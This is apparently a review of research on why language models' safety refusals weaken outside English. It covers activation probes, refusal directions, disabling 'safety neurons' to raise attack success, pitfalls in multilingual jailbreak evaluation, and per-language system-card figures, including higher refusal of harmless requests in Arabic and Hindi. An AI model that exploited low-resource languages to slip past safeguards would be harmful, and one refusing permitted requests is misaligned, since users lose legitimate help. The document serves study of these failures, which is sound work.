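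The researchers looked for signs of harm using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input instead of the text. For each language and layer, they trained a separate probe to classify requests as harmful or harmless from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Each harmful request was paired with a matching harmless one, and the probes were tested on requests left out of their training. The researchers report the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

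In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward on all three models. The models still often failed to refuse in these languages. Qwen, for example, failed to refuse 96% of plain Swahili requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' scores were close to chance in the late layers, so any earlier sign of harm had mostly faded before the model began its answer.

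Swahili is the clearest case where probes can detect harm but it doesn't lead to refusal. The probes could tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones, but both had nearly the same value along the main refusal direction. The values were also nearly the same in Yoruba, Zulu and the other lowest-resource languages, but in those languages the signal of harm was weak.

The researchers sorted each combination of language and layer by type of failure. On all three models, most were "mixed", meaning that the signs of harm and of refusal were both weak. A few cases in the lowest-resource languages lacked a sign of harm. No case combined a strong sign of harm with a suppressed refusal. The paper's claim that models often encode a request as harmful and then comply is therefore plausible for Swahili but too simple as a general account.

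The three models also differ more than the paper suggests when it describes their results as consistent. If a stronger sign of harm led to a stronger sign of refusal, the two should be positively correlated across languages. They were in Qwen (0.53), but the correlation was negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe proves that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of requests, but not that the model uses it. In one pair from *Minionese*, the harmful request is for a letter inciting violence and its harmless counterpart is for a letter encouraging peace. A probe could separate many such pairs by detecting words like "violence", even if the model never combined them into a judgement about the request.

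The high scores in the early layers fit this explanation. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for parts of the activations that predict whether a model's answer will be harmful. They found almost none in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models that Ifebi and colleagues probed. Information about harmful words thus seems to appear well before anything that predicts the answer.

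A probe can fail even when the information is present. The information might be at another token or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. The probe may also have had too few examples, since each activation has about 4,000 numbers and each language has only 770 requests.

The same shortage of data affects Ifebi and colleagues' comparison of the directions their probes used in different languages. In the lowest-resource languages, the directions were 85° to 90° from the English ones, compared with 40° to 65° in high-resource languages. They conclude that the models encode harm differently in low-resource languages. But a probe that learned mostly noise would give the same result, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. Training two probes on separate halves of the English requests would show how large the angle can be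 within one language.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and observe the answers. For example, they could strengthen the sign of harm that the Swahili probe found. If the model then refused harmful Swahili requests and still answered the matched harmless ones, the sign of harm would be real and the model could use it to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave such tests for future work.

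### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Most studies of activations use machine-translated requests, which may not resemble what people write. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili correct machine translations of harmful questions, then write a second version of each question with wording and references from their own culture. Comparing the two versions can help show whether refusal fails because of the language or because of unfamiliar cultural content.

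The researchers calculated a difference in means for each language and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

share retained = (**r**(English) · **r**(other language)) ÷ (**r**(English) · **r**(English))

A share of 100% would mean harmful requests move as far along the English direction as they do in English, and a negative share means they move the opposite way. The table gives the shares at layer 16, first for the literal translations and then for the localised versions.

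| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Apart from Swahili on Llama, no language kept even 10% of the English signal. Localising the questions changed the share by about three percentage points at most, so the change of language accounts for nearly all of the loss. The small effect of localising doesn't mean that culture is unimportant, because little of the signal was left for the cultural wording to weaken.

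Without a comparison language, it is hard to judge how low these shares are. Oppong and colleagues argue that no African language is suitable for models of this size, because developers haven't aligned the models in any of them. German or French could still have shown what share a language with reliable refusals retains. The choice of layer may also have lowered the shares, since Ivanova found that the layer with the strongest match to English varies by language. In Amharic, the tokeniser splits words into so many pieces that the splitting alone could distort the activations.

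The study also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase. The average was about 1%, so the researchers conclude that the models fail to refuse more than 98.8% of the time. But this measure misses refusals worded any other way, so the true refusal rate could be much higher.

The estimates also don't match the table well. Hausa had the highest probability of a standard refusal (3.6% for literal translations), although it retained almost none of the English signal. Swahili had only 0.2%, averaged over the models. However, native speakers who read the answers found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages, as the activations would suggest.

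Mistral's results in Swahili show how a probe can mislead. Oppong and colleagues trained their probe on English requests and applied it unchanged to the other languages, which tests whether harm is represented there as it is in English. The probe often classified harmful Swahili questions as unsafe, even though their activations shifted slightly backwards along the English refusal direction. Mistral also wrote a coherent Swahili answer to at least one harmful request, so it had interpreted that request correctly. These results fit a failure to act on the harm better than a failure to detect it, but the study didn't alter any activations, so it can't confirm the cause.

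### Switching off parts of the model

Two related studies switched off small parts of a model and checked whether refusals failed. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searched the attention components, which move information between tokens, for "safety neurons", units that strongly affect the model's output on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched a different part of each layer for "safety pathways", chains of such units that activate together or influence one another from layer to layer.

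Both teams identified the safety units for each language separately and then selected those shared with English. They disabled either all of a language's safety units or only the shared ones. As a control, they disabled the same number of random units. The table shows the rise in attack success rate in percentage points, with GPT-4o judging whether an answer was harmful.

| Study | Test set | Model | All safety units | Only those shared with English |
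|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvBench | Qwen3-8B | +25.9 | +9.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | +36.8 | +6.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiJail | Qwen3-8B | +32.6 | +11.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B | +36.0 | +5.7 |
| Miao and colleagues | AdvBench | Qwen3-8B | +50.2 | +59.1 |
| Miao and colleagues | AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | +28.9 | +21.3 |
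| Miao and colleagues | MultiJail | Qwen3-8B | +33.5 | +35.2 |
| Miao and colleagues | MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B | +17.2 | +9.8 |

Disabling random units never changed the rate by more than three points, so general damage to the model can't explain these increases. The models use some of the same units to refuse in English and in other languages. The evidence for this shared mechanism is stronger than a probe can provide, because disabling the units changed the answers.

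It is less certain how much of the mechanism is shared. Zhang and colleagues claim that other languages have no safety mechanism of their own and depend entirely on the one for English. They say that disabling the shared neurons has an effect comparable to disabling all safety neurons. But in their own tests, disabling the shared neurons raised the success rate by only 6 to 12 points, while disabling the full set raised it by 26 to 37. The two tests average over different languages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the effect seems to come from neurons that the language doesn't share with English, or from disabling more neurons.

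Miao and colleagues found that disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B led to harmful answers more often than disabling all the safety pathways, which include the shared ones. They don't explain why. Perhaps disabling more units made some answers incoherent, so GPT-4o no longer judged them harmful.

The studies aren't fully independent, because they share two authors and some models and test sets. Both also class every language except English, including Chinese, as low-resource, so their averages are only a rough guide to languages like Yoruba. Both teams then trained the units they had found, but whether this makes a model safer is a separate question from whether the units exist.

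### When refusal and language get mixed up

A shared mechanism can still be tied to particular languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied the three models that the 14-language study used to test its German, Chinese and Thai directions. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of eight languages, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language.

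In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features for harm pointed in directions similar to those for the language itself. In Gemma, they were mostly separate. This affected what happened when the researchers switched off the five harm features for Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept using it.

Replacing Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones had the largest effect on Qwen, where the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, compared with 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. An intervention that makes a model safer in one language could therefore make it less usable in that language, to a degree that depends on the model.

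Of the eight languages, English shared the fewest safety features with the others. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing the English refusal direction disables refusal in nearly every language. Five features per language may be too few to capture a direction that combines many features. The requests also differed. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used indirect or ethically ambiguous questions about technology, while the study of refusal directions used openly harmful instructions. Removing the English direction while the models answer the ambiguous questions would show whether it controls refusal there too.

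## How much of the measured gap between languages is real?

A gap between two languages is real if a model is more likely to give harmful help in one than in the other when asked for the same thing. To measure this, researchers translate a set of prompts, collect a model's answers and have a judge, usually another language model, label them. A mistake at any of these steps can create an apparent gap or hide a real one.

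### Mistranslated prompts

Some translations in MultiJail, a test set of 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate, are wrong. For example, one request asks how to hot-wire a car in the English version but how to warm one up in the Bengali version. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford University study from May 2026, native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and saw noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the translations.

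Mistranslation can bias the measured gap in either direction. If it makes a request harmless and the model answers harmlessly, a careful judge will label the answer safe, which hides any gap. But it can also soften the wording enough to avoid a refusal while keeping enough of the original meaning to produce a harmful answer. The Stanford judge labelled 57% of the answers to the "warm a car" prompt unsafe. Across that study, worse translations were associated with slightly more unsafe answers, so errors tended to widen the gap.

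Even a fluent translation can change what a prompt tests. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a law question whose Danish version turns 200 acres into 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) warns that English names left in a translated prompt produce mixed-language text. Such a prompt partly tests code-switching.

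### Answers from a model that did not understand

Researchers have to decide how to count confused answers, which neither refuse nor give harmful help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how two judges labelled the same Llama-3-8B answers to MultiJail. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 111 safe, 133 unsafe and 71 invalid. The table shows the Swahili attack success rate under each way of counting.

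| Treatment of invalid answers | GPT-4o as judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks | 41% | 42% |
| Leave them out | 59% | 55% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 72% | 65% |

Neither judge found any invalid answers in English, and the English rate is about 3% under all three rules. The gap between Swahili and English can therefore be 39 or 69 points depending on the rule, even with the same judge and the same answers.

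Published studies use all three rules. Upadhyaya and Sikdar told their judges to treat incoherent answers as safe, Shen and colleagues left out irrelevant answers, and *Minionese* counted every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Counting confused answers as safe can hide a gap between languages, and counting them as successful attacks can exaggerate one. Leaving them out is the best way to compare refusals, but the remaining prompts may be the ones that are easier to understand, which may not be typical.

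### Judges that make more mistakes outside English

A judge can miss a harmful answer or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. If we know how often it does each, the rate it will report is:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in both English and Hindi, and the judge misses a tenth of these. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 5% in Hindi, the measured rates are 2.8% and 6.7%, a gap of almost four points that comes entirely from the judge's errors. Such false alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare, as they usually are with commercial models. A judge's errors can also hide a real gap. If the true rates are 10% in English and 20% in Hindi, and the judge misses half of the harmful Hindi answers but makes no other errors, the measured rate is 10% in both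 languages.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this affected its own test set, XSafety. ChatGPT had judged the answers, and two people then labelled 4,000 of them, 250 for each of two models in each of eight languages. The table shows the share of answers that ChatGPT and the people each judged unsafe.

| Language of the request | ChatGPT's answers: judge | ChatGPT's answers: people | LLaMA-2's answers: judge | LLaMA-2's answers: people |
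|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% | 2.3% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 8.0% | 9.5% | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Russian | 12.6% | 8.7% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Hindi | 13.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| Average of all seven other languages | 10.4% | 8.5% | 29.2% | 31.2% |

When human labels replace the judge's, the average gap between English and the other languages falls from 8.4 points to 6.2 for ChatGPT's answers, so about a quarter of it came from the judge. In Hindi, the gap falls from 11.6 points to 7.0. For LLaMA-2, the average gap is 15.2 points with either set of labels. Most of the gap therefore remains, though the human labels may share some errors with the judge. The paper mentions only the annotators' proficiency in English, so they probably read translations of the answers in other languages.

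A more capable judge isn't always more accurate. Wang and colleagues looked at 100 answers in English, Chinese and Hindi on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed. ChatGPT was right about 76 of them, mainly because GPT-4 had labelled 70 safe answers unsafe. Newer judges also disagree with each other in English. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku labelled most answers in one category unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't advise people on regulated subjects. Other judges labelled fewer of them unsafe.

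Judges are also inconsistent when the same content appears in different languages. The highest agreement across languages in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The tasks were general, such as judging summaries, and safety may be easier to label. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers of Indian languages agreed with an automatic judge more often on whether an answer was safe than on how unsafe it was.

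Agreement across languages isn't enough to show that a judge is accurate, because it can make the same mistake in all of them, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out. Researchers also need to compare the judge with native speakers in each language. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), concludes that judges tend to overestimate how well models perform in low-resource languages. If they also overestimate safety in those languages, the measured gap would be smaller than the real one. This is likely for subtle harm, since model judges tested in 28 languages had trouble recognising microaggressions and bias, which depend on context, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

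### Translating the answers back

Some researchers translate every answer into English before judging it, because judges work best in English. Wang and colleagues did this for XSafety. Atil and colleagues judged the answers in their original languages because this was more accurate in their preliminary tests.

Back-translation can bias the measured gap in either direction. The usual Bengali word for "medicine" can also mean "drug", so translation software could turn harmless advice about a child's medicine into advice about giving a child drugs. That would widen the gap. The software could also narrow the gap by garbling the one harmful step in an answer.

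*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tested the effect of back-translation on a related measure, the burden that safety training places on ordinary users, in six languages. Judging English translations instead of the original answers barely changed the average burden. The labels of individual answers changed more, and those from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.8. Back-translation may therefore be acceptable for comparing averages but less reliable for identifying which prompts cause trouble. The result might not hold for languages that translation software handles poorly.

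### One answer per prompt

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Testing each prompt once gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average rate of harmful answers. It can still miss a gap between languages in how often an attacker succeeds after repeated tries.

Suppose a tenth of the English prompts always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do, while every Javanese prompt draws one a tenth of the time. A test with one answer per prompt would report about 10% in both languages. After ten attempts, the attacker would still have succeeded with only 10% of the English prompts, but the expected share in Javanese would be:

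1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

This difference between languages exists in practice, but it is milder. In the Stanford study, which collected ten answers per prompt, models gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages.

### Requests that mean less in another country

An accurate translation can still make a harmful request seem less harmful. One MultiJail prompt asks for a named person's Social Security number, which Americans will recognise as a serious invasion of privacy. Bangladesh has no direct equivalent, so a model may treat the Bengali version as less serious. The Stanford researchers asked native speakers to review 30 perfectly translated prompts that were unusually hard to answer safely in Chinese, Thai or Bengali. The speakers found a cultural mismatch of this kind in 12 of them.

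A translated test can make a model look weaker outside English on harms that speakers of the other language may rarely face. It can also hide a gap by leaving out local harms, such as a scam that imitates a Bangladeshi payment service.

### A formula that separates the causes

The Stanford study tried to separate some of these effects statistically. The researchers sent the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 16 closed models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They tested each model with up to four settings for how randomly it chooses its words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration gave ten answers to each prompt in each language, for a total of 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored them from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers treated 4 and 5 as safe. They left out the 0.7% that were invalid or missing.

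They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

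| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in English | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder this language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ | Any further difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
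| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 1 and the model's safety exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 3, so θ − β = 3. The probability of a safe answer in English is σ(3), or about 95%. In another language, γ adds 0.6 to the difficulty and τ adds 0.4, while δ stays at zero. The margin falls to 2, and the probability of a safe answer falls to σ(2), or about 88%. The share of unsafe answers rises from about 5% to about 12%.

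The same language terms can produce a much larger gap. If the English margin is 0, the probability of a safe answer falls from 50% to 27%, a drop of 23 points instead of 7. Two test sets can therefore show different gaps for the same model and language just because one has harder prompts.

The data can separate the terms because each produces a different pattern. If one model does worse in Swahili on most prompts, δ accounts for it. If all models do worse there on most prompts, γ accounts for it, and if they do worse on only one prompt, τ does. Separating γ from τ also requires an assumption, because adding 1 to γ gives the same predictions as adding 1 to every τ in that language. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and held their τ close to zero.

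Their method for choosing these prompts worked well in simulations where language made some prompts harder and others easier. It failed when language made half of all prompts harder and none easier, choosing affected prompts more often than a random draw would have. In a simulation based on the real estimates, with half the prompts affected, 27% of the chosen ones were affected. The formula also has no term for the judge, so a judge that was too strict about every Javanese answer would raise γ, just as weaker refusals would.

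### Models that fail most often in English

Averaged over all ten languages, the configurations gave unsafe answers to between 2.3% and 28.1% of the prompts. The table shows the range for each family and the number of configurations that failed most often in English.

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe answers | Weakest in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
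| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

English was the weakest language for 22 of the 61 configurations, but those 22 are not independent. The 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each, and the four DeepSeek configurations are all one model. With one setting per model, English was the weakest language for 6 of 16 models.

The difference was by far the clearest for Grok, whose models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. In the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain this. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the rate for one Grok configuration by 3.8 points, much less than the difference between English and Bengali. Smaller differences between models are less certain, since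 the same change raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 6.6% to 9.7%.

Incomprehension also doesn't explain why Grok gave fewer unsafe answers in Javanese than in English. A second model checked Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and found signs that it hadn't understood the language in 2.2% of them. Leaving these out raised the rate of unsafe answers in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still six points below English. The check would have missed some misunderstandings, because it accepted any answer that engaged with the content, even if Grok had misread the request. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that were weakest in English. They found that the English answers complied in detail while those in low-resource languages were short refusals, which points to a real difference in refusals.

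They then repeated the analysis on part of XSafety, with one answer per prompt. English was again the weakest language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, and they took this as confirmation. But eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern, and eight GPT configurations now did. Some change is unsurprising, since XSafety covers six other languages and single answers are noisier. The replication supports the claim that some models are weaker in English but is poor evidence about which ones.

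People wrote the MultiJail prompts in English, so the English versions might work better simply because they are the originals. The XSafety results make this less likely, because most XSafety prompts began in Chinese, as Wang and colleagues explain, and their English versions are therefore translations too. (The Stanford paper wrongly describes them as written in English.) The study offers no mechanism for the pattern. It suggests that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently, which is plausible for Grok but doesn't explain why the balance would differ by language.

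Among these models, language affects the safety of an answer less on average than the model or the prompt does. The researchers compared several ways of predicting whether an answer would be safe, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A prediction based only on the language scored 0.53. One based only on the model scored 0.70, and adding the language raised this only to 0.71. The full formula scored 0.94, or 0.89 without τ. Much of the effect of language therefore seems to come from particular prompts.

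### What the translation errors explain

The Stanford researchers compared τ, the prompt-specific gap, with several measures of translation quality and found a correlation of about −0.10, so translation quality explains roughly 1% of the variation in τ. They conclude that translation errors matter little overall but are important in a few extreme cases.

That conclusion is reasonable for MultiJail, but the 1% understates how much translation can affect the results. If every Javanese translation were slightly awkward, the effect would appear in γ, which this comparison leaves out. MultiJail also used human translators, so the figure is weak evidence about the many test sets that rely on machine translation. And a rare translation error can strongly affect the prompts that contain it while explaining little of the variation across thousands of prompts.

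The prompt about hot-wiring a car accounts for 7 of the 15 largest values of τ, including 8.6 in Swahili and 8.2 in Bengali, when a typical τ is about 0.5. This one prompt heavily influences the paper's finding that gaps are largest for physical crimes, especially theft, and smaller for more abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 involving theft average 4.0. Without the seven hot-wiring values, the average is about 2.1, the same as for bullying or discrimination. Native speakers rated both the Bengali and the Chinese version of the prompt as poor translations, but Chinese isn't among the seven languages with these very large gaps, so we can't be certain that translation caused the gaps in the other six. Weapons and fraud still rank somewhat higher than discrimination, so the broader pattern may be partly real.

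About one in seven MultiJail prompts may not be harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Such prompts make the overall rates hard to interpret, but they probably don't create much of the difference between languages, because the ratings had no significant correlation with τ.

### How far the Stanford results reach

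Many of the 16 models are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not apply to the same companies' largest models. The prompts have also been public since 2023. If a developer trained only on the English versions, its model would look safer in English than it is with new requests, and the measured gap would widen. If the developer trained on all ten versions, the results would hide a real gap.

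The prompts are plain requests, although the paper calls them jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues found with their jailbreak template that gaps between languages can be very different under a stronger attack.

The human checks of the judge were also limited. Two of the paper's authors compared their labels with GPT-5.2's on 30 answers per language. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators used Google Translate for the other languages. Agreement, averaged over the two evaluators, was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese, and 1.00 in Swahili. With so few answers, one or two labels can change these figures a lot, so the perfect score in Swahili doesn't show that the judge is more reliable there than in Bengali.

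### How the test sets were made

Three other multilingual test sets show how the origin of the prompts affects what a gap means.

| Test set | Languages | Size | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 10 | 2,800 per language | Mostly Chinese prompts, machine-translated and corrected by professionals |
| M-ALERT | 5, all European | About 15,000 per language | English prompts, machine-translated and selected by a quality score |
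| LinguaSafe | 12 | About 45,000 in total | A mixture of translated, adapted and newly written prompts |

To build XSafety, Wang and colleagues removed requests tied to China and let translators adjust any that would not be harmful in the target culture. The translators changed 15.5% of the machine translations in a first round and 3.4% in a second. All four models in the original test were safest in English. ChatGPT, for example, gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and an average of 15.9% of the prompts in other languages.

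One part of XSafety can count poor comprehension as unsafe behavior. It consists of 200 multiple-choice questions about physical safety, such as whether to keep warm with antifreeze or a blanket, and a wrong choice counts as unsafe. If each question has two choices, a model that guesses because it can't read the language will get about 100 wrong. Those errors alone would add about 3.6 percentage points to its unsafe rate over the 2,800 prompts.

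*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which has more prompts but covers only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Three systems translated each prompt, and a program selected the translation with the highest quality score. Three of the ten models the researchers examined closely were least safe in English: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small and, by a tiny margin, Gemma-2-9B.

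Most of Llama's gap between English and German comes from propaganda, one of the 32 categories. Its answers in that category were safe 55.1% of the time in English and 96.5% in German. Because the overall score gives every category equal weight, propaganda accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points in the gap. Friedrich and colleagues checked examples by hand and rule out translation as the cause. But in the example they print, the English prompt asks for a "fake news article" about a politician, while the German one asks for a forged article and drops the word "news". The German wording sounds more like a request to fabricate a document. Wording can't be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-4o was less safe in German (62.3%) than in English (74.4%) on the same category.

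They also measured how often a model's answers to the same prompt were all safe or all unsafe across the five languages. QwQ-32B gave safe answers about 97% to 98% of the time in each language, but its answers matched on only 89.4% of the prompts. The researchers see this as a sign that the inconsistency is worse than the averages suggest. Yet if unsafe answers fell on prompts at random, separately in each language, the chance of five safe answers would be:

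0.971 × 0.976 × 0.979 × 0.983 × 0.981 ≈ 0.894

The model chose its words partly at random, so the measured mismatches between answers in different languages could arise even if language made no difference. Running each English prompt five times would show how often the answers differ when the language stays the same.

### Native prompts and translated prompts

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, combined several kinds of prompt because translation alone misses local harms. The resulting dataset has 45,000 entries, according to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026). *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) goes further and defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) starts from 17 sources of regional AI regulation. Both benchmarks are based on the idea that a translated test keeps the definition of harm from the country where its prompts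 were first written.

The same model can give different results on translated prompts and prompts written by native speakers. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts translated into Turkish and 12% of prompts written by Turkish speakers. The native prompts may describe local harms that safety training never covered, or use slang that the model doesn't connect with danger. They may also be harder to answer safely in any language, in which case the English rate for equally hard prompts might be 12% too. The native rate could instead be lower than the translated rate if the native prompts are more explicit.

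Translated prompts are therefore better for comparing languages, provided the translations are sound, while native prompts are better for finding out what speakers face. Mixing the two in one set doesn't combine these advantages. The Stanford researchers note that only some of LinguaSafe's prompts are native, and that those have no matched versions in the other languages. A lower score in one language could then reflect differences in the requests.

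Researchers can separate the effect of language from the effect of local content by testing matched versions of each request, as Oppong and colleagues did on a small scale for four African languages. Neuwinger and colleagues compared English originals with literal translations and localised versions built from the same templates. Comparing the English and literal versions measures the effect of language, and comparing the literal and localised versions measures the effect of local content. Native speakers still have to confirm that all versions of a request are equally harmful.

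## What do developers and public bodies test outside English?

Developers and public bodies now test models in languages other than English, though they often publish less detail than academic researchers do. Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it, and public bodies can recruit native speakers in many countries at once.

### Anthropic's tests in seven languages

Developers usually publish a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate results for seven languages. The prompts come from a handwritten set of 6,000 and include both plain harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive topics. The table compares Opus 4.6 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Unsafe" is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response, and "refused" is the share of harmless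 requests that the model wouldn't answer.

| Language | Opus 4.6, unsafe | Opus 4.6, refused | Sonnet 4.5, unsafe | Sonnet 4.5, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |
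| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |

Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers about three times as often in English as it did on average in the other languages, though the difference is only 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic gives no error margins by language, but its margin for all languages together (±0.05 points) implies well over 10,000 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the higher English rate. Because the rates are so low, a grader that made slightly different mistakes in different languages could still explain it.

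In the two Opus columns, languages with fewer unsafe answers generally had more refusals of harmless requests. Arabic and Hindi had the fewest unsafe answers and the most refusals, so the model seems to have been more cautious in those languages but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also suggests that the model's level of caution differs by language. The model refused about one in 90 harmless requests in Arabic, about three times the rate in English.

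Sonnet 4.5 did worse outside English on both measures, which a difference in caution alone can't explain. The differences on harmless requests were tiny, but it gave unsafe answers twice as often in Korean as in English. Two models from one company can therefore have language gaps in opposite directions, as the Stanford researchers also found when they compared Claude models.

The test was too easy to reveal much about language. Anthropic describes it as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models get almost everything right. The Stanford researchers' formula implies that a gap can be small on easy prompts and still be large on hard ones.

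Anthropic did write a harder test, with 70,000 harmful requests that disguised their purpose and 70,000 harmless ones with elaborate justifications, but ran it only in English. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of the harmful requests. Anthropic compares this with the 99.64% on the original test and notes that a few more requests got through. But the 99.64% is an average over seven languages. The English score on the original test was 99.11%, so the new requests were no harder for Opus 4.6 than the old English ones. (The original test also included a category on explosives that the new one lacked.)

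### One rate for seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, covers the same seven languages but gives only rates pooled across them. When other companies' software used the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, likewise gives pooled rates of 96.34% and 98.54%. These aren't comparable with the February figures, because Anthropic has since updated the test and says it deliberately grades answers strictly.

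A pooled rate can conceal a weak language. Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers to 5.33% of the harmful requests when it had no system prompt. If the rate had been 4% in six of the languages, it would have been 13.3% in the seventh:

7 × 5.33% − 6 × 4% ≈ 13.3%

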